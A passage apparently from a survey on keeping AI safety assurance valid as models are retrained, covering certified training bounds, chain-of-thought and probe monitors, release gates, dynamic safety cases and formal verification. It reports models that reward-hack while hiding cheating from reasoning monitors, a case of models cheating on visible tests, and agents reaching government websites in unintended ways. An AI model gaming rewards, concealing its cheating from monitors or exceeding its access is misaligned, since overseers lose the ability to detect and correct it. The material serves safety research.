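where the x values describe the request and the weights w₁ and w₂ are 0.5 and 0.4. A dangerous request with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 scores 1.4. If an update may move each weight by at most 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, so every permitted update still blocks the request, whatever data it uses. If the limit is 0.2, the lowest score is 0.8 and the guarantee is gone.

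Moving each weight by at most δ changes the score by at most δ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|). The request above has a margin of 0.4, so δ can be as large as 0.4/3, or about 0.13. With 1,000 inputs of size 1 and the same margin, δ could be at most 0.0004, so the weights could barely change as the model learns. The problem is worse in networks with many layers, because the uncertainty in each layer widens the range of possible inputs to the next.

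Wołczyk and colleagues report good results on standard image-classification tests, but their networks are tiny compared with a language model. Their guarantee covers only the old data for which they computed the intervals, so a certificate for 1,000 dangerous requests would not cover a new request with different wording. Developers of large models therefore still rely on freezing each version and testing it again.

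### Monitors that training can mislead

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of cheating. The text is useful evidence only while it reflects what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well.

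*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. During the training run, language about cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of cheats not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that only counted mentions of cheating would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

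Training can reduce a penalty of this kind by making the model either cheat less or write about cheating less. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models that learned to cheat during training. When the researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original outputs, the models still learned to cheat but wrote as if they were solving the problem honestly. This may be because honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original models would have written.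 Developers would then have to recheck the monitor after any change in training, even one that doesn't target the reasoning.

Other monitors read a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google uses small programs of this kind, called probes, to detect misuse of Gemini. The probes needed varied training data to work in new situations. Pairing them with a language model that classifies the text gave the best accuracy while using little computation. Since a probe is trained on one model's activations, engineers would have to test it again after retraining the model. Training a model against the probe could also recreate Google's problem in the activations, which people can't read directly.

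### Acting before the evidence arrives

The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra produced evidence in time. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) describes concerns that researchers raised before the model's planned release in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI could also fall back on GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model it had released that same month.

A release gate like this protects customers from a new version, but the developer's own staff and computers may encounter the model much earlier. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes a statement in which Jain acknowledged this, saying that development should be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users. IANS also mentions OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in unintended ways. The reports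 don't link those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra, but the incidents show why a developer also needs controls on agents that are already running.

An enforcer can hold back each of an agent's actions until it passes a check. Automatic checks are fast enough if the rule is precise, but human reviewers often aren't. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, reviewing an hour of the agent's work takes 100 minutes. *Accountable partial understanding* argues that meetings, sign-offs and audits evolved to match the pace of human work, and that agents produce more than these institutions can handle. Developers can ask people to review only the riskiest actions, but then they depend on a program to identify those actions correctly.

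Going back to an earlier model restores the old weights, but it doesn't recall an email or recover a deleted file. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. If it is moving customer records between two databases, some records may end up in neither, just as the relay lost a packet when the controller replaced its encryption module too early. An agent that operates machinery may have a safe state to return to, but if an agent has already published a faulty program, the program can keep causing damage after the agent stops.

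### Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that helps developers revise the safety case for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The system uses two ideas from self-driving cars. Developers write the argument in a form that software can check for consistency after a change, and they attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, to the argument's claims.

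The system was demonstrated on a safety case about whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Suppose a claim in such a case depends on the model solving at most 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but the model solves 18% after developers give it a new tool. The system would flag the claim and everything that relies on it, and people would decide whether to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model.

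Cârlan and colleagues describe the revisions as semi-automated and acknowledge that the original argument may be wrong. If attackers found a use for the model that none of the hacking tasks covered, the indicator would stay below 10%. An indicator can also improve for a bad reason, as one that counted cheating in written reasoning would have during Google's training run.

*Accountable partial understanding* suggests that developers deliberately break an assumption and measure how long such a system takes to withdraw the claims that depend on it, a delay it calls invalidation latency. If this takes a day and an agent is working throughout, the argument offers no protection during that time.

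### Checking proofs while agents work

Gopinath proposes checking proofs at runtime for teams of agents and other software. Each component has conditions that its state must always satisfy and votes on every proposed change that concerns it. A supervising program, called a parent clock, permits a joint step only if all the components approve it and it meets the shared conditions.

For example, if an agent proposed a payment of $800, a budget component would vote for it only if the month's total stayed below the limit, and an approval component would vote for it only if an authorised person had signed. Gopinath gives a Lean-checked proof that the whole hierarchy satisfies the top-level specification if every component follows its own specification and every parent clock checks its own conditions. This solves the problem of composition for properties that engineers can express in this form.

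Gopinath also wants the specification to set a lower as well as an upper limit on behaviour:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

L_min contains everything the system must be able to do, L_system everything it can do, and L_max everything it is allowed to do. The lower limit rules out a system that refuses every request. When developers change the model or its rules, they would have to show that the new version still satisfies both limits from its current state.

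The network of proof checkers is still a proposal, and there is no proof that a real implementation matches the model. Voting also works only if the conditions for approval are well chosen. If a component in Vaid's experiment had voted for all code that passed the visible tests, it would have approved every successful cheat.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets a more ambitious goal of giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This has the same structure as S, D ⊨ R, with the world model serving as the domain assumptions D.

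Engineers can sometimes verify an AI model's output instead of the model itself. Suppose an AI system plans which power stations to run tomorrow. A verifier could check that the plan keeps every power line below its limit for any demand within a stated range. Developers could then retrain the planner as often as they liked, because each plan would need its own proof anyway. This is more practical than it was in 2024 because proofs now take fewer resources to produce.

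The approach is much harder to apply to a general assistant, because its world model would have to predict how people respond to advice. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that proofs can provide strong guarantees about the physical world, because our models and measurements of it are too incomplete. The objection is weaker for the power stations, since engineers already rely on tested models of electrical networks and can add safety margins. They could also monitor the network and switch to a fallback when it departs from the model, provided they detect the departure in time.

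### Who expects the methods to carry over

Zheng and colleagues argue, with qualifications, that the methods can carry over. They accept that applying formal verification directly to large models raises severe problems of scale and specification. They propose concentrating on the architecture around the model, with explicit interfaces between the parts.

Each interface would have an assume-guarantee contract. A vision model's contract might require a certain level of light and guarantee distance estimates within a stated margin of error. After dark, the model should report "unknown" instead of a confident guess, and a monitor could then hand control to a verified fallback. Engineers already assure self-adaptive systems in a similar way. Gopinath and Dalrymple and colleagues agree that AI systems can benefit from formal guarantees, but they differ about what to prove.

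*Accountable partial understanding* gives a reason for caution even when the architecture is good. Security work traditionally assumes that people analyse software that takes no part in the analysis. An AI agent may write a program, test it and explain why it is safe, so a single misunderstanding could affect all three. The paper proposes keeping evidence separate from the system it concerns, for instance by having someone else write the tests. Lee and colleagues also think that traditional safety arguments are not enough for AI on their own, but they adapt the arguments instead of abandoning them.

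Much of this disagreement depends on how much harm an agent can do without breaking a precise rule. If the agent can only edit files in a sandbox and a person uses the results for a low-risk purpose, verifying the sandbox may provide most of the necessary assurance, however often the model changes. If the agent writes software that a hospital will run, it can produce a harmful program without violating any permission. Developers then need evidence about the quality of the work and the model's conduct, and they have to gather it again after each update.
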